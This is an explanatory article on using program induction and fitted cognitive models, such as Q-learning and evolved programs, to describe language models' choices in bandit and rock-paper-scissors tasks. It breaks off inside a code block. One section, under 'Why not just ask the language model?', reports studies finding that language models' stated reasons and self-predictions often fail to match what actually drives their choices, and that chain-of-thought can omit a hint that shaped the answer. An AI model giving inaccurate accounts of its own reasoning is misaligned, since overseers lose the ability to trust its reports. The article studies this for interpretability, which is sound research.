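# Program induction as an interpretable way to model language model decision-making

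## Writing an agent's choices as a program

Program induction means inferring a program from examples of what it should do. Computer scientists use it to produce code from sample inputs and outputs, and psychologists use closely related methods to describe how people and animals learn from rewards. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model generates text using billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell how it makes a decision just by reading them. With program induction, researchers can study its decisions indirectly. They record what the model does in many situations of the same kind, look for a short program that does the same, and read the program's code.

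The word "model" has two meanings in this field. A language model is the system under study, while a behavioural model is a researcher's description of how that system behaves.

### From history to probabilities

In the loose sense these fields share, an agent is anything that receives observations and acts. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe an agent abstractly as a function from everything it has perceived so far to its next action. For language models, the function has to return probabilities, because the software that runs them usually draws each next word at random from a weighted list, so the same prompt can lead to different choices. A behavioural model is therefore a function that takes an agent's history (its past actions and their results) and returns a probability for each possible next action.

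Histories grow without limit, which makes them awkward inputs. The usual fix is a state, meaning a running summary of the past. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) splits any agent into a map from histories to states and a map from states to probabilities over actions. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, use the same division to study repeated rock-paper-scissors. Their behavioural model has the form

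φ(aₜ, oₜ, rₜ, hₜ, θ) → (pₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁)

where a is the agent's latest move, o the opponent's, r the reward, h the stored state and θ a list of adjustable numbers. Out come the probabilities p for the next move and an updated state.

A function like this can be very short. Suppose an agent chooses again and again between two slot machines, each of which pays out some of the time. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a tutorial for psychologists, include a rule called noisy win-stay-lose-shift. The agent repeats a choice that paid and abandons one that did not, except that with probability ε it ignores the rule and picks at random. In Python-like code:

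```
def next_choice(last, paid, epsilon):
    preferred = last if paid else other(last)
    return {preferred: 1 - epsilon/2, other(preferred): epsilon/2}
```

The halves appear because a random pick selects the preferred machine half the time. With ε at 0.4, the preferred machine has probability 0.8 and the other has probability 0.2.

The "if paid, else" is the program's structure, and ε is a parameter, a number that the code leaves open. Researchers find the two in different ways. Parameters come from fitting, in which an optimiser adjusts the numbers until the recorded choices are as probable as the program can make them. Structure comes from a person's idea or from an automated search over programs. Wang and colleagues nest one process inside the other. An outer loop proposes programs, and for each proposal an inner loop fits at most ten parameters before the program gets its score. Moving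 ε from 0.1 to 0.4 describes a more erratic player of the same strategy, while rewriting the "if" describes a different strategy. (At ε = 1 the strategy vanishes and only guessing is left.)

The parameter ε captures both real randomness in the agent and any pattern the program misses, and the two look alike in a record of choices. For example, an agent following an intricate but fixed rule would look noisy when modeled as win-stay-lose-shift. Another common way to add randomness is the softmax rule, which applies to programs that assign each option k a value Qₖ. Option k is then chosen with probability exp(βQₖ) / Σᵢ exp(βQᵢ), where the sum runs over all options. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the highest-valued option approaches 1.

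### Scoring a program against the record

An agent that follows the slot-machine program with ε = 0.4 and has just won on the left machine might make its next four choices as follows.

| Choice | Previous play | Preferred machine | Agent's choice | Probability of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, paid | left | left | 0.8 |
| 2 | left, did not pay | right | right | 0.8 |
| 3 | right, paid | right | left | 0.2 |
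| 4 | left, paid | left | left | 0.8 |

The standard score is the normalised likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the behavioural model assigned to the choices actually made. *Condition interference in rats performing a choice task* calculates it by multiplying the probabilities for all N choices and taking the Nth root. Here the product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024, and its fourth root is about 0.57. Guessing between two options scores 0.5, so the program does somewhat better than chance. Taking the root makes long and short records comparable, but the guessing baseline still depends on the number of options and is one third in rock-paper-scissors.

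The ordinary average of the same four numbers is 0.65. The geometric mean is lower because a wrong prediction lowers it more than a right one raises it, and a confident wrong prediction lowers it a great deal. If ε is 0.04, the program assigns a probability of 0.98 to the three choices it gets right and 0.02 to the one it gets wrong. The score then drops to 0.37, well below the score for guessing, even though the option the program rated most likely was right as often as before. Fitting would instead raise ε to 0.5, which increases the score from 0.566 to 0.570, the highest this program structure can reach on these four choices.

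A program's score is inflated when it is tested on the same choices used to fit it. As an extreme case, Wilson and Collins describe a "model" with one parameter per choice, each set to whatever the person chose. It fits perfectly but makes no prediction about any other setting. A program should therefore be scored on held-out data, which is behaviour used neither to search for the program nor to fit its parameters. In *Parallel Representation of Value-Based and Finite State-Based Strategies*, Ito and Doya (2015) did this with seven rats choosing between two holes for food. They fitted finite-state machines, models made of a limited number of states and the permitted moves between them, to 101 sessions and scored them on 101 others. The held-out score peaked at eight states and fell with nine or more, because the extra states fitted accidents of the first set of sessions.

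Cross-validation gets more out of limited data. In the two-fold version, researchers split the record into halves, fit on one half and score on the other, then swap the halves and average the scores. This protects against overfitted parameters, but not against a structure chosen after looking at both halves. Wang and colleagues guard against that too by using only the odd-numbered games for their program search and running the two-fold procedure on the even-numbered games. A small leak remains, because they used scores on the even-numbered games to pick the final program from the best of three search runs.

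### Four ways to build the function

*Symbolic program synthesis* takes examples of behaviour and a domain-specific language, which is a small programming language with operations chosen for one kind of task. *Neurosymbolic Models for Computer Graphics* (2023) describes this as a search through the programs that the language can express, usually with a preference for shorter ones. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) uses a simple version to model how people solve puzzles. It builds the smallest programs first, combines them into larger ones, and keeps only one shortest program from each group with identical outputs. The result is an exact rule that a reader can trace by hand. But if the language can't express the agent's real habit, the search will produce a clumsy description or none.

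*Probabilistic programming* uses programs that contain random choices, together with methods for inferring which hidden choices probably produced the observed results. When the hidden item is itself a program, the result is a posterior over programs, which is each candidate's probability given the observed behaviour. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write many candidate Python programs from a short record of an agent's observations and actions, then weight the programs by Bayesian inference. In one of their illustrations, a household robot picks up a toy. It might be tidying toys into the bedroom or putting them on chairs in the living room, and the programs for both explanations keep substantial weight until the robot sets the toy on a chair. The weights show a reader which explanations are still plausible, which a single best program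 would hide.

In a *fitted cognitive model*, a researcher first writes the structure based on a theory, and each part represents a proposed mental step, such as learning values from rewards. Fitting the model to a record of choices and outcomes gives parameter values, such as a learning rate, and a score for comparing the theory with its rivals. The usefulness of the parameter values depends heavily on whether the theory is roughly right, because fitting gives a learning rate even for an agent that never learns. Wilson and Collins recommend that, before interpreting the values, researchers simulate choices from known parameters and check whether fitting recovers them. They warn that even successful recovery is a best case, because real choices come from a more complicated process than the model.

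A *neural predictor* is a trained neural network that predicts an agent's choices without stating a readable rule. It needs the same records as a program, often a lot of them, and returns the same kind of probabilities. Wang and colleagues used a small recurrent network that updates 8 or 16 hidden numbers per layer with each move of a game. Inspecting those numbers explains little, but the network is still useful for comparison. If it scores 0.70 on held-out choices and a readable program scores 0.57, the agent has regularities that the program lacks. If the network scores no higher than the program, the program may still be missing patterns, because a poorly trained network can miss them too.

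Program synthesis and cognitive modelling can overlap. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for programs with fitted parameters, then treated the best programs as hypotheses about cognition.

### Prediction, summary and mechanism

If a program scores well on held-out choices, concluding that the agent "uses" it conflates three claims that need different evidence.

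The weakest claim about such a program is that it predicts the agent's choices, and a held-out score is enough to establish this for situations like those in the record. A neural predictor can meet this standard without being readable. A stronger claim is that the program usefully summarises the choices, which also requires the code to be short and clear enough for a person to work out what the agent will probably do next, or to see how two agents differ. Win-stay-lose-shift, which scores 0.57, is a clear summary but a mediocre predictor, and whether it is good enough depends on what the reader wants it for.

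The strongest claim is that the program matches the mechanism, the internal causal process that produces the choice. No predictive score, however high, can establish this. Russell and Subramanian separate the agent function, which specifies what the agent does, from the agent program that implements it, and many programs can implement one function. For example, the code above implements win-stay-lose-shift by checking the last choice and whether it was rewarded. Ito and Doya point out that a machine with two states, "prefer left" and "prefer right", also produces the strategy. After each play, the machine enters the state for the option it just played if that option was rewarded, and the state for the other option if it was not. At the next choice it has only this preference, with no memory of the last choice or its outcome. If it departs from its preference with the same noise as the code,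 the two give identical choice probabilities after any sequence of plays, so a researcher could not tell from any record of choices which one was running.

The rock-paper-scissors experiments show how large the gap can be between a program and the process it models. Wang and colleagues' programs carry tables of numbers from one round to the next, but they queried the language models afresh for every round, with all earlier rounds written out in the prompt. A language model would therefore have to rebuild any equivalent of the program's state from the transcript each time. It may well do so, but the paper does not assume this, and presents the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as ground truth about how the agents decide. Testing those hypotheses further requires causal interventions on the inputs or on the network's internal states.

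For many purposes, a program only needs to predict the agent's choices and summarize them well. The mechanism behind those choices starts to matter when someone relies on the program in situations unlike any in the record, where two programs that have always agreed may predict different choices.

### Why not just ask the language model?

Language models, unlike rats, can explain their choices. If those explanations were reliable, there would be little point in reconstructing a rule from the choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tests their reliability by comparing the reason a model gives for a choice with the reason its other choices imply.

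Freedman and Toni had language models choose between two options, each described by four attributes at a low, medium or high level. When the options were drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither drug was better on all four. The language model also had to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice. Freedman and Toni then fitted a simple behavioural model to the choices on 400 training problems. This model multiplies the difference between the options on each attribute by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into the probability of choosing one option over the other. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is treated as the inferred driver of that choice.

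On held-out problems, the behavioural model matched 80.4% of the choices, pooled over four families of language model and three subject areas. The attribute that the language model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. That is still far better than naming one of four attributes at random. The answers were not careless, since the language models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as packaging symmetry, when the researchers swapped one in. Mismatches were also more common when the two largest contributions were nearly equal (42.0%, measured against the driver of the choice actually made) than when one attribute clearly dominated (11.0%).

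The inferred driver is only an estimate, so a mismatch could come from an error in the behavioural model. Freedman and Toni checked 314 mismatches by deleting attributes from the prompt. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of them, and removing the stated one changed it in 36.0%. The fitted weights were therefore the better guide to what affected the decision, though the stated attribute often mattered too. These results come from artificial two-way choices, and the deletions covered only three of the experimental settings, so it would be rash to apply the percentages to an agent working on a long task.

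Asking language models to predict their own behaviour seems to work even less well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between what they said they would do in a described situation and what they did. Reasoning written out before an answer is harder to judge. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a hint in the prompt can affect the answer through this reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions the hint, so an omission does not prove that the reasoning was irrelevant to the answer. A behavioural model can be built without settling this question, since it needs only the choices. In the rock-paper-scissors games, the choices were the only data available, because the prompt told the language models to output only their move.

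## Cognitive models written by hand and by automated search

Most cognitive models begin with a psychologist writing a rule by hand. For choices that earn rewards, the usual starting point is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate Q of what each option is worth. After choosing an option and receiving a reward r, it corrects that option's estimate:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the reward and the estimate. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap the agent closes. Psychologists call this update the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The softmax rule then turns the estimates into choice probabilities.

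Suppose an option has Q = 0.5, α is 0.2 and the option pays 1. The prediction error is 0.5, so Q rises by 0.2 × 0.5 to 0.6. If the only other option is worth 0.4 and β is 5, the probability of choosing the first option again is

exp(5 × 0.6) / [exp(5 × 0.6) + exp(5 × 0.4)] ≈ 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) ≈ 0.73

Before the reward, the probability of choosing the option was 0.62. If the option had given no reward, Q would have dropped to 0.4 and the probability of choosing each option would have been 0.5. Win-stay-lose-shift uses only the last result, while Q-learning accumulates results, so one loss does not make a Q-learning agent abandon an option that has been rewarded well for a long time.

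### Hand-written models of language models

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, fitted one hand-written model to the choices of 28 language models and to the pooled choices of 46 people. In their task, the player has four buttons that each show red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must name the biased button, and only that answer scores points.

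The model tracks beliefs rather than values, because presses earn no reward. Each red multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so one green more than cancels two reds. An ideal player tracks these odds exactly, always presses the most probable button available, and names the most probable one at the end. This strategy wins 67.8% of games. People won about 61%, as did the best language model, and blind guessing wins 25%.

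The fitted parameters measure departures from the ideal. One describes memory. When it is zero, every outcome counts equally. When it is positive, older outcomes count for less, and when it is negative, the first outcomes dominate and later ones count for little. Another parameter describes how strongly the final answer favours the button the player believes is most likely. With perfect memory and no favourite buttons, the model raises each button's probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1. A player whose beliefs are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% names the leading button 60% of the time with a power of 1, 86% with a power of 2, and nearly 100% with a very large power. Other parameters measure a preference for particular letters, a tendency to press the same button again, and attempts to press buttons that the game has temporarily hidden.

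Eight of the language models played at both low and high reasoning effort, writing little or a lot of reasoning before each move. More reasoning cut the losses from poor final answers by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the losses from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0. This may be because, in the fitted models, more reasoning moved the memory parameter towards zero and made the final answers much sharper, but strengthened the link between beliefs and presses less. In the weakest language models the sharpness was near zero, so they gathered evidence but hardly used it. A success rate alone would not show that people had the opposite profile to the language models at high effort. People chose their presses almost ideally and lost most of their points at the final answer.

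For every agent, the fitted model predicted held-out choices better than a baseline that uses only how often the agent picks each button, but this baseline is easy to beat. Simulation gives a stronger reason to trust the parameters. When Guiomar and colleagues simulated new games with the fitted models, the losses correlated with the real ones at 0.95 for final answers and 0.75 for presses. The parameters also passed a recovery check on simulated choices, except for the memory parameter in agents that choose almost at random. That parameter is hard to estimate because the choices of an agent that ignores the evidence reveal little about how it remembers that evidence.

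An earlier experiment used the Q-learning rule itself to model a language model's choices. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) had Claude v1.3, a model now long out of date, visit four imaginary casinos 24 times each. Every casino had two slot machines, each with a 25% or 75% chance of paying 50 cents and otherwise paying nothing. The prompt listed all earlier results and asked for the next choice. The researchers ran this 50 times and fitted two models to each run, ordinary Q-learning and a version with separate learning rates for results that were better than expected (α⁺) and worse than expected (α⁻).

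A model with an extra parameter nearly always fits a little better, so they compared the two by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, N the number of choices and L the probability of the whole record under the fitted model. A lower score is better. With 96 choices, a second learning rate adds ln 96, about 4.6 points, so it has to make the record roughly ten times more probable to lower the score. It did, and the average posterior probability of the two-rate model was 0.93. The fitted rates were far apart, at 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones.

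With these numbers, a machine's value rises quickly after wins and falls slowly after losses. If the value starts at 0.25 dollars, midway between losing and winning, one win raises it to 0.25 + 0.87 × 0.25, or about 0.47. A loss then lowers it only to 0.42, and it takes six losses in a row after the win to bring it back below 0.25.

The pattern depended on the wording of the task. When the prompt also gave the result for the machine Claude had not chosen, Claude learned more from bad surprises than from good ones about that machine. When the prompt attributed some plays to "someone else", a single learning rate was enough for those plays. People behave similarly in matched experiments, and so did small networks that Schubert and colleagues trained from scratch to earn as much as possible in such tasks. The networks' behavior suggests the lopsided updating may be a good strategy there rather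 than a defect.

### What the learning rate measures

When a person or a rat learns which machine pays, something in the brain changes, but Claude's weights did not change during the casino task. Only the record in the prompt changed between choices, as in the rock-paper-scissors games. Researchers call this use of the prompt in-context learning, and it does not require the network to store or compute anything like Q.

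The update still has a clear meaning for such a system, which becomes visible when one writes it out in full. After n rewards from the same option,

Q = (1 − α)ⁿQ₀ + α[rₙ + (1 − α)rₙ₋₁ + (1 − α)²rₙ₋₂ + …]

where Q₀ is the starting value. With α = 0.2, the latest reward has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128. For a language model, then, the learning rate describes how strongly each result listed in the prompt affects the next choice, and how quickly that influence fades with age. Researchers could test the description by shuffling the list. A language model that merely counts wins would choose as before, while Q-learning predicts that moving the wins to the end of the list makes the option more attractive.

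A fitted parameter describes a language model in a particular setup, because the prompt strongly affects the model's behavior. Schubert and colleagues got different learning rates from the same network by changing who the prompt said had played. In the button task, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b was slow to update its memory at low reasoning effort and had a nearly perfect memory at high effort, with identical weights. A statement such as "Claude has a learning rate of 0.87" is therefore incomplete without a description of the setup.

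The softmax parameter, β, also needs careful interpretation. Schubert and colleagues ran Claude at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always takes the most probable next word instead of drawing one at random, so Claude's choices contained almost no randomness. Any unpredictability that β accounts for must therefore come mostly from patterns the fitted model misses or prompt details it ignores, such as the randomly assigned letters on the machines.

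The lopsided learning rates could also partly reflect a tendency to repeat the last choice. An agent with this tendency will often return to a machine after a loss, which looks like ignoring bad news. Neither of the two models that Schubert and colleagues compared in the basic task had a term for repetition, so this tendency may explain some of the gap between 0.87 and 0.10. They acknowledge in general terms that another process could produce the pattern. The model of Guiomar and colleagues includes a repetition term for presses, which was largest in several of the weakest language models.

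Guiomar and colleagues also looked for signs of the fitted memory inside gpt-oss-20b. In one example game, the evidence favoured button C until around the eleventh round, then button A. At high reasoning effort, the network's internal activity shifted from the pattern typical of choosing C to the one typical of choosing A a few rounds after the evidence changed. At low effort it stayed near the C pattern, as the persistent memory in the fitted model predicted. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single game and is only correlational, because the researchers made no causal intervention.

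Even a well-checked hand-written model is limited by what its writer thought of. According to *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), such models are often built for one domain and do not extend easily to open-ended language, and their parameters can become harder to estimate reliably as the models grow more complex. A researcher who suspects that Q-learning is missing something can add a repetition term, then a forgetting term, but has time to write and fit only a small fraction of the possible rules.

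### Letting a language model write the candidates

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues used a language model to write cognitive models. They adapted FunSearch, a tool that *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* presents for mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. The same is true of models of behaviour. A good model of a rat's behaviour is hard to devise, but a computer can quickly measure how well a given model predicts what the rat does.

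The search is evolutionary, meaning it keeps a population of programs, changes them and favours the better ones.

1. The software picks earlier programs from the population as parents. In the first round, the only parent is a simple program supplied by the researchers.
2. A language model receives the parents' code and writes a changed version. Every version must be a behavioural model with a stored state, like the rock-paper-scissors programs of Wang and colleagues.
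3. An inner loop fits the new program's parameters separately for each person or animal, using part of that subject's sessions.
4. The software scores the fitted program on the subject's remaining sessions. It discards programs that crash.
5. The program joins the population with its score, and higher-scoring programs are more likely to become parents in later rounds.

An edit can be as small as one line. For a task with two options, the language model might take ordinary Q-learning and add a rule for the option that the agent did not choose:

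```
Q[choice] += alpha * (reward - Q[choice])
Q[other]  += drift * (average_reward - Q[other])   # new line
```

The new line makes a neglected option's value drift towards the average reward. The inner loop finds the best values of `alpha` and `drift` for each subject, so the language model does not have to set the rate of drift. If the best `drift` is zero for everyone, the new program behaves exactly like its parent and fits no better. Fitting the parameters separately also prevents a good program from being rejected only because it was proposed with poor parameter values.

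Castro and colleagues ran the search on records of people choosing among four options, rats choosing between two, and fruit flies choosing between odours in a maze. Researchers had already spent years improving hand-written models for each task. The discovered programs predicted behaviour better than the best of those models in all three species, which is much harder than beating plain Q-learning.

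In a follow-up study, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) applied a stronger evolutionary tool, AlphaEvolve, to five datasets. They searched for programs using data from half of the subjects and evaluated the winning programs on the other half. For people choosing among four options, the winning program's average normalised likelihood was 5.8 percentage points higher than the best hand-written model's. The gain was only about 0.5 points for rats, flies and monkeys in similar tasks, and 1.4 points for rats in a two-stage task.

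If a new program raises the score per choice from 0.600 to 0.605, it makes a sequence of 1,000 choices about 4,000 times more probable. A long record can therefore provide strong evidence that the new program is better, but the difference is negligible for predicting only the rat's next move.

The best-fitting programs were also hard to read. Kasenberg and colleagues measured complexity by Halstead effort, which estimates the work a programmer would need to understand code from its numbers of variables and operations. The best-fitting programs were on average 12.7 times as complex as the hand-written models. A second round of evolution therefore rewarded simplicity and rejected any program whose fit fell below a set floor. With the lowest floor, the resulting programs needed only 59% of the effort of the hand-written ones. Of the evolved programs, 54 of 58 still predicted significantly better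 than the hand-written models.

In the program for the human data, the update for the chosen option can be reduced to a rule in which the latest reward replaces the option's old value, which is Q-learning with α = 1. On first reading, the update looked like ordinary Q-learning, but automatic tests that removed pieces of the code showed that the simpler rule was enough. The values of the other options drifted towards a running average of recent rewards.

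Together these two rules predict that a high reward on the last play makes a person more likely to repeat the choice, but high rewards before that make the person more likely to switch. This is because the earlier rewards have raised the values of the alternatives but left no trace in the value of the chosen option. Ordinary Q-learning predicts that all these rewards favour repeating. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the records and found the pattern the rules predicted. This matters more than a gain in score, because the program led them to a regularity that no one had set out to fit. The researchers' first reading of the code was wrong, however, which shows that variable names and familiar-looking lines can mislead.

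### A smaller search and its checks

Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, tried a much lighter procedure called GeCCo. Their prompt contains a description of the task, some participants' choices, instructions on the form of the code, and a simple model as a template. The language model proposes three cognitive models as Python functions. Ordinary optimisation software fits these to other participants' choices and computes their BIC. The next prompt includes the best model so far and a list of the parameters already tried. After ten rounds, they compare the best model with the best published one on a third group of participants. Each task takes at most eight hours on four graphics processors, using language models that anyone can download.

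Rmus and colleagues tested this on four kinds of human task. In the first, people judged which of two products was better from the ratings of four experts of differing reliability. In the second, they chose between two slot machines and saw the results of both. The third required planning over two steps. In the fourth, people learned either three or six associations at once, to strain their memory. The table gives the average BIC, where lower is better.

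| Task | Best published model | Best generated model |
|---|---|---|
| Product ratings | 51.97 | 39.40 |
| Slot machines | 85.24 | 77.97 |
| Two-step planning | 437.38 | 432.47 |
| Memory load | 275.20 | 267.25 |

The generated models had the lower average in every comparison, although the difference in planning could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). In the product task, part of the advantage comes from the penalty for parameters, because the published model fits a separate weight for each expert, while the generated one fits only a single discount on the less reliable experts. Psychologists had treated following the best expert and counting all votes equally as separate strategies, but the generated model can reproduce either one, or anything in between, by adjusting the discount.

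Nobody knows the right model of a person, so a good fit to people cannot show that the procedure finds the right model. Rmus and colleagues therefore also ran the procedure on choices simulated by programs they had written. In the product task, it recovered two simple rules, one relying on a single expert and the other comparing ratings across all the experts. In the slot-machine task, it recovered Q-learning with two learning rates.

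The last simulated agent exposed a weakness in the procedure. The agent was a Q-learner with an added tendency to repeat its choices, but the procedure returned a model with decaying values. Rmus and colleagues count this as a close match, and the two models do behave similarly, because an agent also becomes more likely to repeat its choice when the value of the unchosen option fades. However, one model explains the repetition as habit and the other as forgetting.

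The best generated model of the human slot-machine choices also included forgetting and no repetition term, and the researchers suggest that forgetting makes the repetition term unnecessary. But their procedure wrote a forgetting rule even when the agent that produced the data had a habit, so finding one in the model of human choices is weak evidence that people forget rather than act from habit.

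Rmus and colleagues removed parts of the prompt, one at a time or in combination, and reran the search to find out which parts mattered. Feedback from earlier rounds had the largest effect, lowering the BIC by about 17 points. The participants' data lowered it by 13, the task description by 10 and the template by 9. The language model therefore used the behavioural data and the results of its earlier attempts to write better candidates, rather than only reproducing a standard model for a familiar task.

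They also used a method called LogProber to check whether the language model had memorised the material. LogProber measures how quickly a text becomes predictable to the language model, since a memorised text soon becomes easy to continue. Scores above 1 suggest memorisation. The prompts scored between 0.02 and 0.65, and the memory task scored highest.

This result concerns only the wording and data in the prompts, so it cannot rule out that the language model had learned the published theories in training. It almost certainly had, because Q-learning and its variants are standard textbook material. The template for the slot-machine task even contained separate learning rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. Such prior knowledge does not undermine the predictions, because the third group of participants still provides a fair test of them, but it makes it harder to call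 a familiar mechanism a discovery.

### Moving the search to language models

Castro and colleagues developed their method on people, rats and flies, and Rmus and colleagues tested theirs on people. Both methods could also be applied to language models. The software needs only a record of choices and outcomes, which a language model can easily produce, and a way to score predictions. Wang and colleagues have already run an evolutionary search of this kind on language models playing rock-paper-scissors.

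Psychologists' habit of fitting parameters to each subject needs rethinking for language models. Different rats learn at different speeds, but 50 runs of one language model with the same instructions are 50 samples from one subject. Schubert and colleagues treated each run as a separate participant in their statistics. A small p-value from such a test means the result is repeatable for that model and prompt, but it gives no reason to expect the same result from another language model.

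The second is the vocabulary. The evolved programs of Kasenberg and colleagues are full of names such as "learning rate" and "perseveration", because the language model that wrote them learned to code partly from the scientific literature. These names connect a program to a century of animal experiments when it models a rat, but to very little when it models a chatbot. In a chatbot model, a variable called `memory` may reflect only that the whole game is still in the prompt.

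## Programs evolved from rock-paper-scissors play

Wang and colleagues applied their search to rock-paper-scissors play by people, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did. The programs evolved for these three language models contain larger opponent models, the parts of a program that predict the other player's next move, which may explain their higher win rates. The win rates are clear from the records, but this explanation is less certain, and judging it requires reading the code closely.

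### The games

A player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability can't be exploited. If both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But random play wins only a third of the rounds on average, so a player who wants to win more often has to find a pattern in the opponent's moves.

The human records come from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people played against computer opponents, or bots. Each game lasted 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Seven of the 15 bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. One of the easy ones cycled from rock to paper to scissors, and another copied the player's last move. Two harder bots repeated their move or stepped forwards or backwards in that cycle, depending on whether they had just won, lost or tied. The hardest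 of the seven also took its own previous step into account. The other eight bots adapted by counting patterns in the player's moves, predicting the next move and playing whatever would beat it.

Each language model played 20 games against each bot, or 90,000 choices in all. Every player won well above chance against the easy fixed bots, and none did much better than chance against the hardest fixed bot. Against the next two hardest, people and GPT OSS 120B also did about as well as chance, while the other three language models did better. These three approached their best win rate sooner than people, who eventually reached a similar level. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect it could not use the lengthening transcript. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of the time, while the other three models won slightly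 more than a third.

Wang and colleagues matched the two experiments as closely as they could, but people had to remember the moves and results of earlier rounds, while the language models had the full transcript and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. The comparison might have been fairer if people could have taken notes.

### Searching for fit and simplicity together

For each of the five sets of records, AlphaEvolve started from a program that gives the three moves equal probability regardless of earlier rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself one of the players under study, wrote the changes that produced the candidate programs for all five. Its prompt told it to act as an expert in game theory, psychology and neuroscience, and asked for models of *human* behaviour. If the same prompt was used for the language models' games, it would have steered the search for their programs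 towards ideas from human psychology.

The search rewarded high cross-validated likelihood and low Halstead effort, the measure of code complexity that Kasenberg and colleagues used. No single program is best on both, so the search produces a Pareto frontier. A program is on the frontier if no other program fits better while being at least as simple.

Wang and colleagues chose one program from each frontier to read. Writing ℓ(φ) for the held-out score of program φ, they took the simplest φ on the frontier for which

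ℓ(φ) > ℓₘₐₓ − 0.005

where ℓₘₐₓ is the best held-out score of any program in the search. Imagine three programs that score 0.507, 0.504 and 0.498, each simpler than the one before. The rule selects the second, because the third falls 0.009 short of the best. They call the selected program "simplest-but-best".

The 0.005 threshold is a judgement about how much accuracy to give up for readability. As with the small gains for rats, a difference this small can reflect real regularities in a long record, so the rule may discard some of them. The rule also uses the held-out scores to choose the program, which adds to the small leak of held-out information from picking the best of three runs.

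### How well the programs predict

Wang and colleagues compared the best-fitting programs, selected without trading any fit for simplicity, with three baselines. The Nash baseline is random guessing, which scores 0.333 for every player.

The second baseline, experience-weighted attraction, comes from behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play games. It gives each move an "attraction" that rises with the points the move earned and with the points it would have earned in rounds when the player chose something else. The original version has no memory for sequences, so Wang and colleagues extended it to keep a separate table of attractions for each of the 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations of both players' moves in the last two rounds. Their version also keeps a second set of tables from the opponent's point of view to forecast the opponent's move. Each combination occurs fewer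 than four times on average in a 300-round game, so the tables may fill too slowly to help much.

The third baseline is a neural predictor, the small recurrent network described earlier.

The evolved programs predicted every player's choices significantly better than the attraction model (p < 0.001 in each case). They did about as well as the network for people and GPT OSS 120B, and better for the other three language models. Wang and colleagues think the network overfitted. The result for the attraction model is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers built this version themselves for the comparison.

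### Predicting one player with another's program

Players whose programs look different may still behave alike. To check for this, Wang and colleagues tested each player's simplest-but-best program on the games of all five players. They refitted the parameters to each new set of games but kept the code fixed, so the test compares program structures. If a program predicts another player badly even after its learning rates are refitted, it lacks some structure present in that player's choices.

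The scores form a five-by-five matrix. Only scores on the same player's games are comparable, because some players are easier to predict than others. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro's games. The table below lists these figures with the size of the two main tables in each program.

| Program evolved for | Entries in value table | Entries in opponent model | Score on Gemini 2.5 Pro's games |
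|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 9 | 0.507 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 9 | 0.507 |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 | 27 | 0.506 |
| People | 27 | 3 | 0.476 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 | 0.403 |

The programs for the three stronger language models are nearly interchangeable in rock-paper-scissors. They differ more on GPT 5.1's games, where the Gemini programs fall up to 0.017 short of the best program. The program evolved from human play predicts language models' games less well than the programs evolved for those models, which in turn predict people's games less well than the human program does. Wang and colleagues conclude that models designed for people miss part of what language models do.

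The matrix also suggests that small differences between programs can be weak evidence of differences between models. The Gemini 2.5 Flash program has a bias towards changing moves that the Gemini 2.5 Pro program lacks, but it predicts Gemini 2.5 Pro equally well.

### Inside the Gemini 2.5 Pro program

The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro has ten parameters and two main parts, a value table and an opponent model. The simplified version below shows what it does after each round. `me` and `opp` are the moves just played, and `me_before` and `opp_before` are the moves from the previous round.

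```
Q = decay * Q                                    # old values fade
V = Q[me_before, opp_before]                     # values for that situation
rate = win_rate if reward > 0 else other_rate
V[me] += rate * (reward - V[me])
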